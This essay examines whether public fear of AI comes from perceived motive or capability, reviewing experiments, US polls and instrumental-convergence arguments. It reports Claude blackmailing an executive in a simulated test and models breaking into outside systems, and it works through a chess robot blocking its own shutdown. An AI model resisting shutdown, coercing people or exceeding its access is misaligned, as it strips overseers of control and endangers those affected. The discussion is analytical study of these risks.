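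Even the loss of confidence in safety testing could have either cause. One passage warns that an AI might hide its goals to pass a safety test. Another describes a failure that involved no motive, in which Microsoft's chatbot Tay began producing offensive tweets within a day of its release even though its makers had filtered its training data.

Hou and colleagues conclude that a text's content may matter more than its style. This is reasonable, but it is not evidence that motive is unimportant, because much of the alarming content was about motive.

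Hou and colleagues also asked people to describe a picture of a conversation between a person and a chatbot, before and after reading. People who had read the warnings used more human-like language the second time. If the effect is real, seeing AI as more human may be a result of fear as well as a cause of it. Hou and colleagues call the evidence strong, but the Bayes factor was 2.67, which is inconclusive by their own standard, and people described a different picture each time.

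### Trust, blame and threat

Other experiments have measured trust instead of alarm. Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, asked 954 people to choose between pairs of fictional AI products, such as two drones or two tutoring apps. One product in each pair, picked at random, was described in human-like terms and the other in mechanical terms. Asked which they would trust more for their own use, people chose the product with the human-like description 2,544 times out of 4,985, or 51 per cent, which is close enough to half to be due to chance.

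The type of product seemed to matter more. When the human-like description presented the product as an agent that monitors or chooses things, people picked it 55 per cent of the time for recommendation systems and personal assistants, but only 47 per cent of the time for autonomous vehicles and drones. The second figure could easily be due to chance, and the two figures come from separate rounds of the study. If the difference is real, people may welcome independence more in an app that suggests films than in a machine that could injure someone.

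The participants' comments suggest that many distrusted both products and chose the one that could do less damage. One wrote, "I would trust AI more to transport goods than people," which is a judgement about the stakes rather than the verbs used.

*The impact of labeling automotive AI as trustworthy or reliable* (Dorsch and Deroy, 2025) came closer to changing an apparent motive. Its 478 participants read guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI and then judged AI that assists drivers. Those who read about trustworthy AI agreed more that such technologies "care about our well-being". They did not blame the AI any more or less when something went wrong, and they were no more willing to use it.

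This seems to show that people can credit a machine with good intentions without changing their other judgements of it. However, participants had just read in the guidelines that trustworthy AI should care about ethical norms, so they may have been repeating this. The study also provides little evidence about hostile intentions, which might matter more.

Grammar can affect how much people blame one another. Petersen and Almor (2025), in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, describe an experiment in which readers blamed a Mrs Smith more for a restaurant fire if they read that she "toppled the candle" than if they read that "the candle toppled". Another team has since replicated this result.

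Petersen and Almor tried something similar with 122 students and a fictional chatbot called Dr. A.I., whose advice put several people in hospital and killed one. In one version Dr. A.I. "made an error", and in the other it merely generated a dangerous recommendation. Students rated the AI's responsibility at 49.9 out of 100 in the first version and 49.1 in the second. The wording made a difference only among students with little experience of AI, who held it more responsible when the text presented it as an agent.

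Petersen and Almor also report that this version made students hold the company less responsible. But that effect appears only in a statistical model that accounts for experience, and the company's raw average was slightly higher in that version (72.1 compared with 69.3). Hou and colleagues, with a much larger sample of people without technical training, found moderate evidence that wording does not change how responsible people think AI is.

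*First-Person Plural (Versus Singular) Pronoun Use Is Linked to Greater Perception* (2025) links using "we" rather than "I" to a greater perceived threat from AI, and the explanation it proposes involves an expansion of scope. If this means that "we" brings a larger group of people to mind, the pronoun changes who seems to be in danger, but not necessarily what the AI seems to want. Wording could then affect alarm without affecting perceived intention.

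### Why the results differ

Inie and colleagues distinguish between describing a system in human terms, as when a newspaper says a chatbot "understands" its users, and designing it to seem human, as when the chatbot itself says "I understand." Readers can dismiss the newspaper's wording as a figure of speech, but they may find it harder to ignore a machine that talks to them.

Two studies used a simulated chatbot that called itself either "I" or "the system", and answered either in text alone or in text and speech. In *Believing Anthropomorphism* (2024), which had 2,165 participants, people saw the chatbot as more human-like when it also spoke. In *Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models* (2026), Cohn, Cooper and colleagues compared four generations and found that participants aged 18 to 26 consistently saw it as less human-like than the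 other generations did, so the same design can affect one audience more than another.

A human-like design can also make people less worried. Reani, He and Bao (2026), in *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, showed 1,256 people several designs for a system that helps with financial decisions. The human-like designs indirectly lowered perceived risk by increasing trust. A study that mixed friendly and threatening machines might find no average effect because one lowered worry and the other raised it.

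The strength of the wording matters too. Petersen and Almor cite a study in which some factory workers read about a robot called Paul who "waits patiently" while the employees have lunch, and others read about a robot in idle mode. The first group saw the robot as more human-like. A name and a virtue suggest a person more strongly than a verb such as "learn" does. A later study with technology students did not find the same effect, possibly because the students knew more about robots.

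Finally, Hou and colleagues' participants spent an average of 38 minutes on the whole task, and almost nine in ten had used a chatbot. They had probably spent years reading about machines that think and decide. A few pages describing AI in mechanical terms were unlikely to undo that, and some readers of the plain version may have translated it back into human terms. If human-like language affects readers gradually, most of its effect would not appear in a single session.

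### What the null result says about perceived intention

Hou and colleagues did not ask whether the AI seemed to have intentions, so their null result could mean either that the wording failed to change perceived intention or that it changed it without affecting people's opinions. Only the second would count against version A.

The first seems more likely. People who read the human-like versions did not describe the chatbot in noticeably more human terms than the others did, although the evidence for this was weak (a Bayes factor of 2.9).

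Even if the wording did change perceived intention a little, the resulting change in alarm might have been too small to detect. In the first Corion experiment, a 63-point rise in rated autonomy went with a rise of d = 0.28 in perceived harm. Suppose that human-like verbs raise perceived intention by 10 points on a similar scale, and that alarm rises in proportion:

d = 0.28 × 10 / 63 = 0.044

By the same sample-size formula as before, a study would need about 8,100 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of this size. Hou and colleagues had about 360 for each kind of wording, so they would probably have found no effect even if version A is true. Their result still counts against the stronger claim that a few pages of text with verbs such as "thinks" and "decides" are enough to cause noticeable alarm.

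## What surveys show people fear, and how it changed as AI advanced

Surveys show what people already worry about when they think of real AI, though they cannot isolate causes as experiments can. Most of the detailed polling comes from the United States, where several organisations asked about AI in September and October 2026.

### Humans using AI, or AI acting alone

Quinnipiac University came closest to asking about apparent intention. In September 2026 it asked Americans whether they worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents doing the harm. In *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), it reports that 52 per cent chose humans and 33 per cent chose the agents. Most of the others gave no opinion.

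The answers are the opposite of what we would expect if the public mainly feared machines with wishes of their own. The 19-point gap is also too large to be chance. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a March poll with the same title as the September one, had a margin of error of 3.3 points. If the September poll was about as precise, the gap has a margin of error of about 6 points.

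Many of the 52 per cent who chose humans may still have been reacting to intention, because someone who uses AI to harm humanity has a harmful purpose. The warmth and competence theory predicts the most alarm when ill intent and ability are combined, and here the human supplies the intent while the AI supplies only the ability.

People who chose the agents did not necessarily see a motive in them either. One person may picture an agent that hates people, and another an agent that deletes the wrong files. The question had no option for a powerful system that does damage without any human or machine intending it. It therefore compares two possible sources of intention, and is little help in deciding whether motive alarms people more than capability does (version B).

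In the same poll, 73 per cent were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Since 33 per cent put autonomous agents first, at least 40 per cent of adults were concerned about human survival but did not put the agents first. Some of them may expect humans to use AI to cause a catastrophe, while others may fear the agents too, but less than they fear people.

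People can report both fears when they do not have to choose between them. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published twelve days before the Quinnipiac results, found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, though this was not their most common worry about the models.

Americans also distrust the people in charge of AI. In Quinnipiac University's September poll, 74 per cent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. In March, 47 per cent thought the people and organisations leading AI development did not represent their interests, up from 37 per cent in April 2025 (Quinnipiac University, 2026). Only 5 per cent thought they did.

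People can feel this kind of distrust without suspecting malice. An executive who never thinks about the public's interests is like Hawking's engineer, who floods the anthill without any ill will toward the ants. But someone who tells a pollster she fears AI may be thinking of the people who own it. Zhao and colleagues ran into the same difficulty: beliefs about plots by AI were hard to tell apart from beliefs about plots using AI.

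### Whose motive each fear needs

Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota, told reporters that his biggest worry about AI was that it could put him and other people out of work. He imagined self-driving trucks going up and down the interstate day and night. He also brought up *The Terminator* and said that people relate to it. The film's robots want to kill people, but self-driving trucks could put Theusch out of work without any motive, if they drove well enough for a haulage company to prefer them.

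Theusch's remarks come from Associated Press' *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), which reports a poll the news agency ran with the research organisation NORC. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting the country's workers. People gave similar priority to losing control of AI, which may suggest a machine with a will of its own, and to harm to workers, which requires only capable machines and employers who want to save money.

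Job losses are among the most widespread fears about AI. Gallup (2026) found that 79 per cent of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs over the next ten years. In a March 2026 YouGov survey about technology in general, large majorities were concerned about its effects on misinformation, privacy and government surveillance. The table sorts these worries by what would have to be true for them to come about.

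| Worry | Share | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| AI will reduce the number of jobs | 79% (Gallup) | Capability, and employers who want to save money |
| AI is developing too fast | 64% (Associated Press) | No particular motive |
| Technology's effect on misinformation | 84% (YouGov) | A human motive, or a system that makes mistakes |
| Technology's effect on personal privacy | 83% (YouGov) | Usually a human motive |
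| Technology's effect on government surveillance | 76% (YouGov) | A human motive |
| Humans using AI to harm humanity | 52% (Quinnipiac University) | A human motive and a capable AI |
| Autonomous AI agents harming humanity | 33% (Quinnipiac University) | An AI motive, or a fault in a capable AI |
| AI threatening human survival | 73% (Quinnipiac University) | Could be any of these |

The percentages can't be used to rank these fears, because someone who was somewhat concerned about both privacy and surveillance counted towards both figures but had to choose between humans and agents. Still, only the fear of autonomous agents is mainly about a machine having a motive, and people could fear such agents without thinking they have one.

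The job figures are evidence against the complaint that people overlook AI that is merely powerful. A defender of the complaint could fairly reply that Hawking and Russell were talking about catastrophes, not job losses. These polls cannot settle the matter, because none of them included a question about a catastrophe that a capable system causes without anyone intending it.

The fear of losing control is the hardest to classify. A self-driving car can escape its passenger's control because it prefers a different route, because its brakes have failed, or because it reacts faster than a human could intervene. Pollsters who ask about "human control" do not usually say which of these they mean. Slovic's research suggests that people can dread something they cannot control even when it has no motive, so support for keeping AI under control is not good evidence that people see intentions in it.

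Pollsters also influence the answers by choosing what to mention. In 2023, YouGov found that people were more likely to say they were concerned about human extinction when the question named a possible cause. This is illogical because extinction from one cause cannot be more likely than extinction from any cause at all. A question about AI agents that harm people may therefore create some of the concern it measures.

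Open questions avoid this problem. Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025) draws on polling of more than 10,000 Americans between April and August 2025, two thirds of whom did not trust AI to be safe. When people explained in their own words why AI was unsafe, their main reasons were that it produces inaccurate information, that bad actors can misuse it, and that there is too little control and regulation. Inaccuracy is a lack of capability, and misuse depends on a human's motive rather than the AI's. The idea that AI has desires of its own was not among the main reasons, although answers might have been different a year later.

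Most people do not seem to picture a machine with feelings. Clearer Thinking, which publishes psychological research online, compared 16 concerns about AI and found that people worried least, by a clear margin, about the possibility of AI suffering. It suggested that many people find AI consciousness implausible. If so, they might still imagine an AI with goals, but probably not one that resents how it is treated.

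In March, Quinnipiac University pollsters asked people to suppose that an AI tool had proved more accurate than a human at reading medical scans. Only 3 per cent would rely on the tool alone, 14 per cent would rely on a human alone, and 81 per cent wanted both. Wanting both is much milder than alarm, but few people thought the tool's proven skill was enough reason to leave humans out, even though such a tool has no obvious wishes of its own.

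### Does fear come from ignorance?

People who make this complaint often suggest that the public fears AI's motives because it knows AI mainly from films. The polls give mixed evidence for this. In Quinnipiac University's March poll, 50 per cent of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned about it, compared with 31 per cent of those who said they knew hardly anything. The first group was also the most likely to be very excited about AI, at 12 per cent compared with 3 per cent.

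People who use AI seem to view it more favourably. In a poll from the same month, YouGov (2026) found that 47 per cent of Americans expected AI to have mostly or entirely negative effects on society. The figure was 62 per cent among those who had seen others use AI but had never used it themselves. People who dislike AI may avoid it, so this does not show that using AI reassures people. Those who claim to know about AI also may not understand how it works, and some of the self-described experts may have learned what they know from alarming news.

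### From concern to policy

People who saw AI as riskier were more likely to support both slowing its development and banning advanced systems, according to *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025). The paper analysed the 2023 wave of the Sentience Institute's Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. People who trusted the government were also more likely to favour regulation, while those who trusted AI companies or AI itself were less likely to.

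These are correlations, and they do not conflict with the Corion experiments, where autonomy raised perceived harm but not support for bans. People's settled views about danger and regulation may be correlated even if reading a page of text changes only one of them.

By September 2026, limits on AI were popular. In Quinnipiac University's poll, 86 per cent wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Given four options for the pace of development, 30 per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47 per cent wanted them to slow down. People could support any of these measures because they feared hostile machines, careless companies or job losses.

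People can also oppose AI projects for reasons unrelated to what AI might do. In Quinnipiac University's March poll, 65 per cent opposed building an AI data centre in their community. The pollsters offered opponents three reasons, and 72 per cent chose electricity costs, 64 per cent water use and 41 per cent noise. Fear of AI was not on the list, so the poll doesn't show how many would have chosen it. But using opposition to data centres as a measure of alarm about AI would count many people who are worried about electricity costs.

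### Why some people rejected the extinction warning in 2023

If capability alarms people only when a motive seems present (version C), then people who are not alarmed should sometimes cite the lack of a motive. A 2023 survey offers a rough check. That year, the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling on the world to prioritize reducing the risk of human extinction from AI, alongside other large-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war.

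Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, found that 59 per cent of Americans agreed with the CAIS statement on AI and 26 per cent disagreed. It then asked a new sample to explain their answers, and 31.2 per cent of this sample disagreed. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* groups their reasons by theme. One person could mention several.

| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed |
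|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| AI will stay under human control | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not sentient, sophisticated or autonomous enough | 5.0% |
| The fear is science fiction | 2.9% |

A few people reasoned almost exactly as version C predicts. One thought AI was unlikely "to have a reason to take over" because it does not experience emotion. But such answers were rare. The 5.0 per cent who doubted that AI was sentient, sophisticated or autonomous enough were only about 1.6 per cent of all respondents (0.050 × 31.2), and some of them meant intelligence, not motive. Including everyone who expected AI to stay under human control raises the total to at most 4.3 per cent.

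Doubts about capability were probably more common. Of the 21.6 per cent who said that AI was not yet a threat, many thought it was too weak to be one. One person pointed out that Siri, Apple's voice assistant, could not even take dictation reliably. This is the opposite of what the complaint would lead us to expect, since these people were less worried because they had noticed how little AI could do.

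The most common reason, that other problems mattered more, also fits poorly with Gilbert's argument that people neglect dangers without a villain. Many who gave it named climate change, which, like a powerful AI without goals, has no motive. Others named pandemics, but the statement had already mentioned those. One person thought environmental change would wipe out humanity "way way sooner" than AI could begin to, which suggests that urgency mattered more to them than intention.

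People's explanations are imperfect evidence of why they hold a view, because they may not know the real cause or may give whichever reason is easiest to put into words. Someone who finds AI unthreatening because it seems to have no desires may write only that nuclear war is worse, particularly since the statement prompts that comparison. The theme "AI will not cause extinction" restates the disagreement more than it explains it. The percentages also come from a small group. Two respondents made up 0.6 per cent, which implies that about 330 people disagreed and that about 17 of them gave the reasons in the 5.0 per cent group.

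Rethink Priorities did not systematically analyse the comments of people who agreed with the statement, so the alarmed and the unalarmed cannot be compared on how often they mentioned what AI might want. That comparison would have been a better test. The answers also date from 2023. The people who said "not yet" were judging systems far weaker than those of 2026, and some of them may have changed their minds since.

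### How concern changed before the summer of 2026

Researchers need polls that repeat the same question to find out whether capability or apparent motive has influenced opinion more over time. Our World in Data notes that such polls are rare for AI. Even the AIMS analysis by Bullock and colleagues covers a single year, so it provides a baseline but can't show how opinion changed.

Quinnipiac University asked people about AI in April 2025 and again in March 2026, after a period of rapid progress, and Gallup asked about jobs in both years. YouGov asked people to tick words that described their feelings about advances in AI, first in 2024 (YouGov, 2024) and again in spring 2026 (YouGov, 2026).

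| Question | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in my daily life (Quinnipiac University) | 44% (April 2025) | 55% (March 2026) |
| AI will reduce job opportunities (Quinnipiac University) | 56% (April 2025) | 70% (March 2026) |
| AI may make my own job obsolete, workers only (Quinnipiac University) | 21% (April 2025) | 30% (March 2026) |
| AI will reduce the number of US jobs (Gallup) | 73% (2025) | 79% (2026) |
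| I feel cautious about AI (YouGov, YouGov) | 54% (2024) | 54% (April 2026) |
| I feel concerned about AI (YouGov, YouGov) | 49% (2024) | 47% (April 2026) |

The largest increase was in the share expecting fewer jobs, a fear that doesn't depend on believing AI has motives. In Quinnipiac University's March poll, 51 per cent said AI was developing faster than they had expected, and the share who had used it to research a topic had risen from 37 to 51 per cent in a year. These results are probably the best survey evidence that capability can raise alarm by itself.

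This evidence is not conclusive, because reports of AI misbehaving also appeared during the same months. In June 2025, two months after the earlier Quinnipiac poll, Anthropic published its account of the test in which Claude blackmailed an executive. Expectations about jobs also depend on the economy and on what employers say about their plans, so a rise in this fear need not come from better AI.

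Greater capability does not always increase concern, either. In May 2023, Quinnipiac first asked workers whether they were concerned that AI might make their own jobs obsolete, and 24 per cent were. Two years later, AI had improved but the figure was 21 per cent. It then rose to 30 per cent. If people were reacting to capability, they did so with a delay, or only once AI could do something that mattered in their own work.

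The share of people expecting AI to do more harm than good in daily life rose by 11 points, while the share with no opinion fell from 18 to 11 per cent and the share expecting more good fell from 38 to 34 per cent. On balance, more of the increase in pessimism came from people who previously had no opinion than from optimists who changed their minds.

The feelings about AI that people reported in YouGov's surveys hardly changed in two years. This does not necessarily contradict Quinnipiac's results, because people who had already ticked "concerned" could not show that they had become more concerned. People may also have come to expect more harm from AI without feeling much differently about it.

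Concern was still rising just before the events of that summer. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), based on a survey of US adults from June 22 to 28, 2026, reports that Americans had grown more concerned over the years, that young adults' concern was still climbing, and that more people worried about job losses. A year earlier, YouGov had found Americans increasingly likely to expect AI to have negative effects on society.

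### What happened after the reports of misbehaviour

Between July 30 and September 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real outside systems during security tests. If apparent motive strongly affects public opinion, concern should have risen sharply afterwards.

Some measures did rise. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on September 20, 39 per cent of respondents thought AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36 per cent in August and the highest share since the pollsters first asked in March (Lange, *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, 2026). YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) describes a poll from the same weekend, and its *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reports a similar trend in the United Kingdom.

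The Reuters/Ipsos increase is small. For a rise from 36 to 39 per cent to pass the usual test of significance, each poll would need about

n = 2 × 0.375 × 0.625 × (1.96 / 0.03)² = 2,000

people, where 0.375 is the average of the two shares and 0.03 is the difference between them. With 1,000 people in each poll, a 3-point rise could easily be chance. The August poll also came after the first disclosure, so it does not show what people thought before any of this happened.

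In Quinnipiac's polls, the share expecting AI to do more harm than good in daily life did not move in the same direction. It was 55 per cent in March and 53 per cent in September, which Quinnipiac called "little changed". If both polls had a margin of error of 3.3 points, the margin for the change between them is about 4.7 points (3.3 × √2). The true change could therefore be anything from a fall of almost 7 points to a rise of almost 3, but a jump like the previous year's is very unlikely.

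This flat result and the rising concern YouGov found can both be right. People who read that an AI broke into a company may worry more about society without expecting their own daily lives to get worse, just as people in March were more pessimistic about jobs in general than about their own. Also, the people most likely to become pessimistic may already have done so by March.

Headlines sometimes made the public sound more frightened than the polls could show. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) covered a Politico poll on whether AI could destroy humanity. Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that about two thirds of respondents saw at least a moderate risk. People can believe in a risk without being terrified of it. When YouGov asked Americans about their feelings towards AI in 2024, only 22 per cent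 said they were scared.

### Liberals and conservatives

YouGov's question about AI ending the human race provides the longest repeated comparison on extinction, and its results are the hardest to explain by events. In YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023), a November 2023 survey of 1,989 US adults, 43 per cent gave one of the two most concerned answers. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* tracks the question from 2023 to September 2026. The share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42 to 61 per cent, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45 to 44 per cent.

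A large swing among liberals is compatible with a modest change overall. In a May 2026 survey by CBS News (2026), liberals made up 27 per cent of the sample and conservatives 31 per cent. With those proportions, the two groups together would raise national concern by

0.27 × 19 − 0.31 × 1 = 4.8 points

before any change among moderates.

Liberals and conservatives lived through the same improvements in AI and the same reports of misbehaviour, so these can explain the difference between the two groups only if one group heard more about them or interpreted them differently. Politics may explain part of the difference. According to the Associated Press, President Trump, a Republican, has argued against slowing AI development because of competition with China, and about three quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans think AI is developing too fast.

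The partisan gap existed before the summer. In Quinnipiac University's March poll, 49 per cent of Democrats and 28 per cent of Republicans were very concerned about AI. But Clearer Thinking found that political alignment had no significant effect on overall concern, so the gap may depend on the question or on when people answered it.

### Why timing cannot separate the causes

It is tempting to explain each movement in the polls by whatever happened just before it. The trouble is that between any two polls, several things change at once:

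change in concern = effect of new capabilities + effect of reported misbehaviour + effect of everything else

The polls supply only the number on the left. Guessing the rest can go wrong, as Quinnipiac's question about harm in daily life shows. If the 11-point rise between April 2025 and March 2026 came entirely from improving AI, at a steady rate of slightly less than one point a month, six more months of progress should have added almost 6 points and brought the total to about 61 per cent. The actual figure was 53 per cent. If news of AI misbehaving was the only other influence, it must have lowered pessimism by about 8 points.

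Hardly anyone would believe this. More likely, concern does not rise steadily with capability, or something else raised it in the first period or lowered it in the second. With so few polls, many explanations fit the figures equally well.

Even with a perfect series of polls, it would be hard to tell whether apparent intention or capability had alarmed people, because a report that an AI has misbehaved usually also shows what it can do. A model that breaks into a real company's systems has shown considerable skill, whatever it was trying to achieve. People who became more worried after the disclosures may have thought that the models wanted to escape, that they were dangerously good at hacking, or that the companies testing them were careless. Polls taken before and after the news would show the same rise in worry whichever of these was the reason.

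The disclosures also coincided with other alarming news. Quinnipiac University's September poll followed what the university called "recent warnings about rogue AI agents", and YouGov's British poll followed a week of warnings about AI. By October, according to the Associated Press, leaders of some of the companies building the most advanced models were calling for a slowdown. When the head of an AI company says that AI is dangerous, people may worry because of who is speaking, without forming any view of the AI's intentions.

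Capability also improves gradually, so anyone looking for jumps in opinion will find it easier to credit a scandal, which has a specific date, than the slow progress that may have mattered more. Gilbert thought that the public also fails to notice dangers that grow slowly. If so, capability might affect opinion mainly on the rare days when a striking achievement makes the news.

Pollsters could separate these causes better by combining a regular survey with an experiment. They could ask the same questions every week and randomly assign each respondent to read one real news story, or none, before the questions about AI. One story might describe an AI that solved a famous mathematical problem, another an AI that disobeyed its operators without doing anything difficult, and a third a fraud in which criminals used AI. Weekly averages among people who saw no story would show how opinion was changing,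 and differences between the groups would show which kinds of news can change it.

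## When a system's motive is good evidence of danger

Experiments and polls show how people react to apparent motives, but not whether those reactions are justified. Ames and Fiske's participants overestimated the damage that a man had already done on purpose. But it can be reasonable to expect more future damage from something that is pursuing an outcome.

### Why a search is more dangerous than a fault

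Suppose a city's water system has 100 components, and the supply fails if any one of 5 critical components does. A random fault is equally likely to hit any component, so it hits a critical one 5 per cent of the time. A computer system that is trying to cut off the water will look for a critical component.

Let g be the probability that the system is trying to do this, and c the probability that it can identify a critical component if it tries. If it isn't trying, or can't identify one, it does no better than a random fault. The chance that the water fails is then

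chance = g × c + (1 − g × c) × 0.05 = 0.05 + 0.95 × g × c

| | Low capability (c = 0.1) | High capability (c = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Not trying (g = 0) | 5% | 5% |
| Trying (g = 1) | 14.5% | 90.5% |

In this example, goal-directedness and capability multiply each other. Greater capability raises the danger by 76 percentage points if the system is trying to cut off the water, and not at all if it isn't. Version C predicts the same pattern in people's alarm, so people who reacted that way would be judging this system correctly.

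A system that searches for weak points also gets round defences. If engineers make four of the five critical components harmless, the risk from a random fault falls from 5 to 1 per cent. But if the capable system can find the fifth as easily as it found the others, its chance of success hardly changes, at 90.1 per cent.

A system with a motive to cause harm can also try again if it fails. Even with low capability, at least one of ten independent attempts would succeed about 79 per cent of the time. Ten random faults would cut off the water about 40 per cent of the time, but when a random fault does no harm, nothing is motivated to cause another.

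*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes simple AI agents that adapted to each other's defences in a game of hide-and-seek. The hiders learned to build barriers out of movable blocks, and the seekers learned to get over them with ramps.

How much damage a search for weak points adds depends on how the target is built. In *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks*, Albert, Jeong and Barabási simulated random failures and targeted attacks on a map of the internet. Removing the most connected 2.5 per cent of nodes more than tripled the average distance between those that remained, while removing the same share at random did not change it. In an artificial network where every node had about the same number of links, it made little difference which nodes they removed. The "attacker" was a rule for deleting the most connected node first, so the extra damage came from the selection and not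 from ill will.

Risk analysts make a similar distinction between accidents and enemies. In *Intelligent Adversary Risk Analysis*, Parnell, Smith and Moxley (2010) point out that, unlike natural disasters and engineering failures, terrorists and hostile states can observe weaknesses and change their plans. In Newswise's *Risk analysts propose new ways to assess terrorist risk*, Parnell warned that treating an enemy's decisions as random hazards may underestimate the risk. This supports paying attention to motive when one exists, but it cannot show that a particular AI has one.

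### Harm without a motive in the machine

A system can also do a great deal of harm without searching for anything. Suppose that hospitals use a program for a million decisions a year, and that each decision has a 1 in 100,000 chance of seriously harming someone:

expected harms = 1,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 10

The program has no motive, but it is almost certain to harm somebody. A more capable version could even harm more people in total. If it makes mistakes half as often, and hospitals therefore use it for five million decisions, the expected number of harms rises to 25. That might still be an improvement, because doctors making those decisions themselves might have harmed more people.

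A capable tool also serves whatever motive its user has. A saboteur who knows little about water systems might have the 14.5 per cent chance in the table, but a 90.5 per cent chance with a program that identifies critical components. The multiplication still holds, but the person supplies the goal and the program supplies most of the capability. Anyone who checked only the program for a motive would find none and might wrongly conclude that it was safe. This may be why some Americans told Quinnipiac that they feared human users more than autonomous agents.

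Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) make the same point about catastrophes in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, arguing that people can misuse systems with little autonomy to do severe harm. They warn against multiplying capability, autonomy and access as if one formula covered every danger. The formula for the water system fits a search but not the hospital program, whose expected harm depends on how often people use it and how often it is wrong.

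A goal can therefore be strong evidence of danger while the lack of one is only weak evidence of safety.

### Why the goal matters and malice does not

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in a 2008 talk that even a chess-playing robot could be dangerous. In the transcript, *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) defined an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal, whatever the goal is and however engineers built the system. Like Russell's coffee-fetching robot, a chess robot has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) wrote that his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble understanding the argument.

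The robot does not need consciousness or feelings, such as a fear of death or a dislike of its owner, to resist being switched off. Suppose it chooses whichever action earns more points, and earns one point for each game it plays. If it lets its owner switch it off, it earns nothing more. If it blocks the switch, it loses 10 games' worth of time but can then play 10,000 more, for a net gain of 9,990 points, so it will block the switch.

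The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised the argument in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) as the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain intermediate goals, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources, because these are useful for a wide range of final goals. One of his examples is a machine whose only final goal is to calculate the digits of pi. It might cooperate with people while this helped its calculations, but it would have a reason to destroy them if it expected to calculate more digits without them.

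Even a modest goal might not limit the resources a machine tries to gather. Bostrom imagined a machine whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep recounting them, because each check slightly raises the probability that there really are 32. If checking has no downside for the machine, it has a reason to keep gathering resources for more checks.

Like Hawking's engineer, these machines do harm because people are in the way. Malice would still matter, because a malicious machine would look for ways to hurt people even when they were not in its way. But someone who worries only after seeing signs of malice will overlook the danger from indifferent machines.

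### Does a useful goal lead to dangerous behaviour?

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) thinks that this argument infers too quickly what an agent will do from what would be useful to it. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. To show that AI is likely to take power from humanity, one would have to show that many agents would pursue power even when it meant sacrificing those values.

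Omohundro's conclusion about the chess robot depends on chess being its only goal. If its designers also deducted 20,000 points for disobeying its owner, blocking the switch would leave it about 10,000 points worse off, so it would let the owner switch it off.

Thorstad also doubts that designers will give advanced systems such crude goals. He asked GPT-4o, a language model, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only goal was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It refused to consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research. This is some evidence that language models can recognise when a goal has limits, but a system's answer to a hypothetical question is a weak guide to what it will do. Claude, for example, resorted to blackmail in Anthropic's simulated test. But blackmail is far less extreme than taking over the world, so the test does not establish the stronger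 claim that Thorstad disputes.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the argument. He asks what an agent would probably do if we knew nothing about its final goals and treated them as random. In a simplified example, a machine must choose between two doors, one leading to a single outcome and the other to a choice of three. If each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be its favourite, it will choose the second door three times out of four, so keeping options open is useful on average.

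But if each door leads to two outcomes, we cannot predict an agent's choice without knowing what it wants. Tarsney therefore finds "at least an element of truth" in the claim that agents will tend to pursue power, but thinks it may be of limited use in predicting their behavior. He expects it to be more useful when an agent has a good chance of gaining almost complete power, since that would leave nearly every outcome open.

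Thorstad objects to counting outcomes in this way. Suppose that being switched off led to a hundred harmless states, such as counting sheep, instead of one. The same reasoning would then predict that most machines would choose to be switched off. He also points out that training makes some goals far more likely than others, just as a decent person's upbringing does. This seems right, so people who want to know how dangerous a system is should find out what its training rewards, as well as whether it has goals.

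Thorstad's criticism doesn't affect the water example, because that example starts with a system that is already trying to do something harmful. How often real systems will have such aims is still an open question.

### Two meanings of "wanting"

When AI researchers say that a system "wants" something, they usually mean only that it is goal-directed. Ordinary people may imagine a machine with free will that changes its goals, as Corion did when it gave up its calculations. But Bostrom argues that a capable agent would usually try to keep its final goals, since it is less likely to achieve them if it stops pursuing them. By this reasoning, the machine to worry about is one that, unlike Corion, keeps its original goal.

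Everyday language adds to the confusion. Bostrom's example is someone complaining that their car "didn't want to start this morning", which attributes a motive to a machine that is pursuing nothing. He also thinks Omohundro's term for useful intermediate goals, "drives", is misleading because it suggests an urge that a person feels and tries to resist. Many people have good reasons to file a tax return, for example, without feeling a drive to do it.

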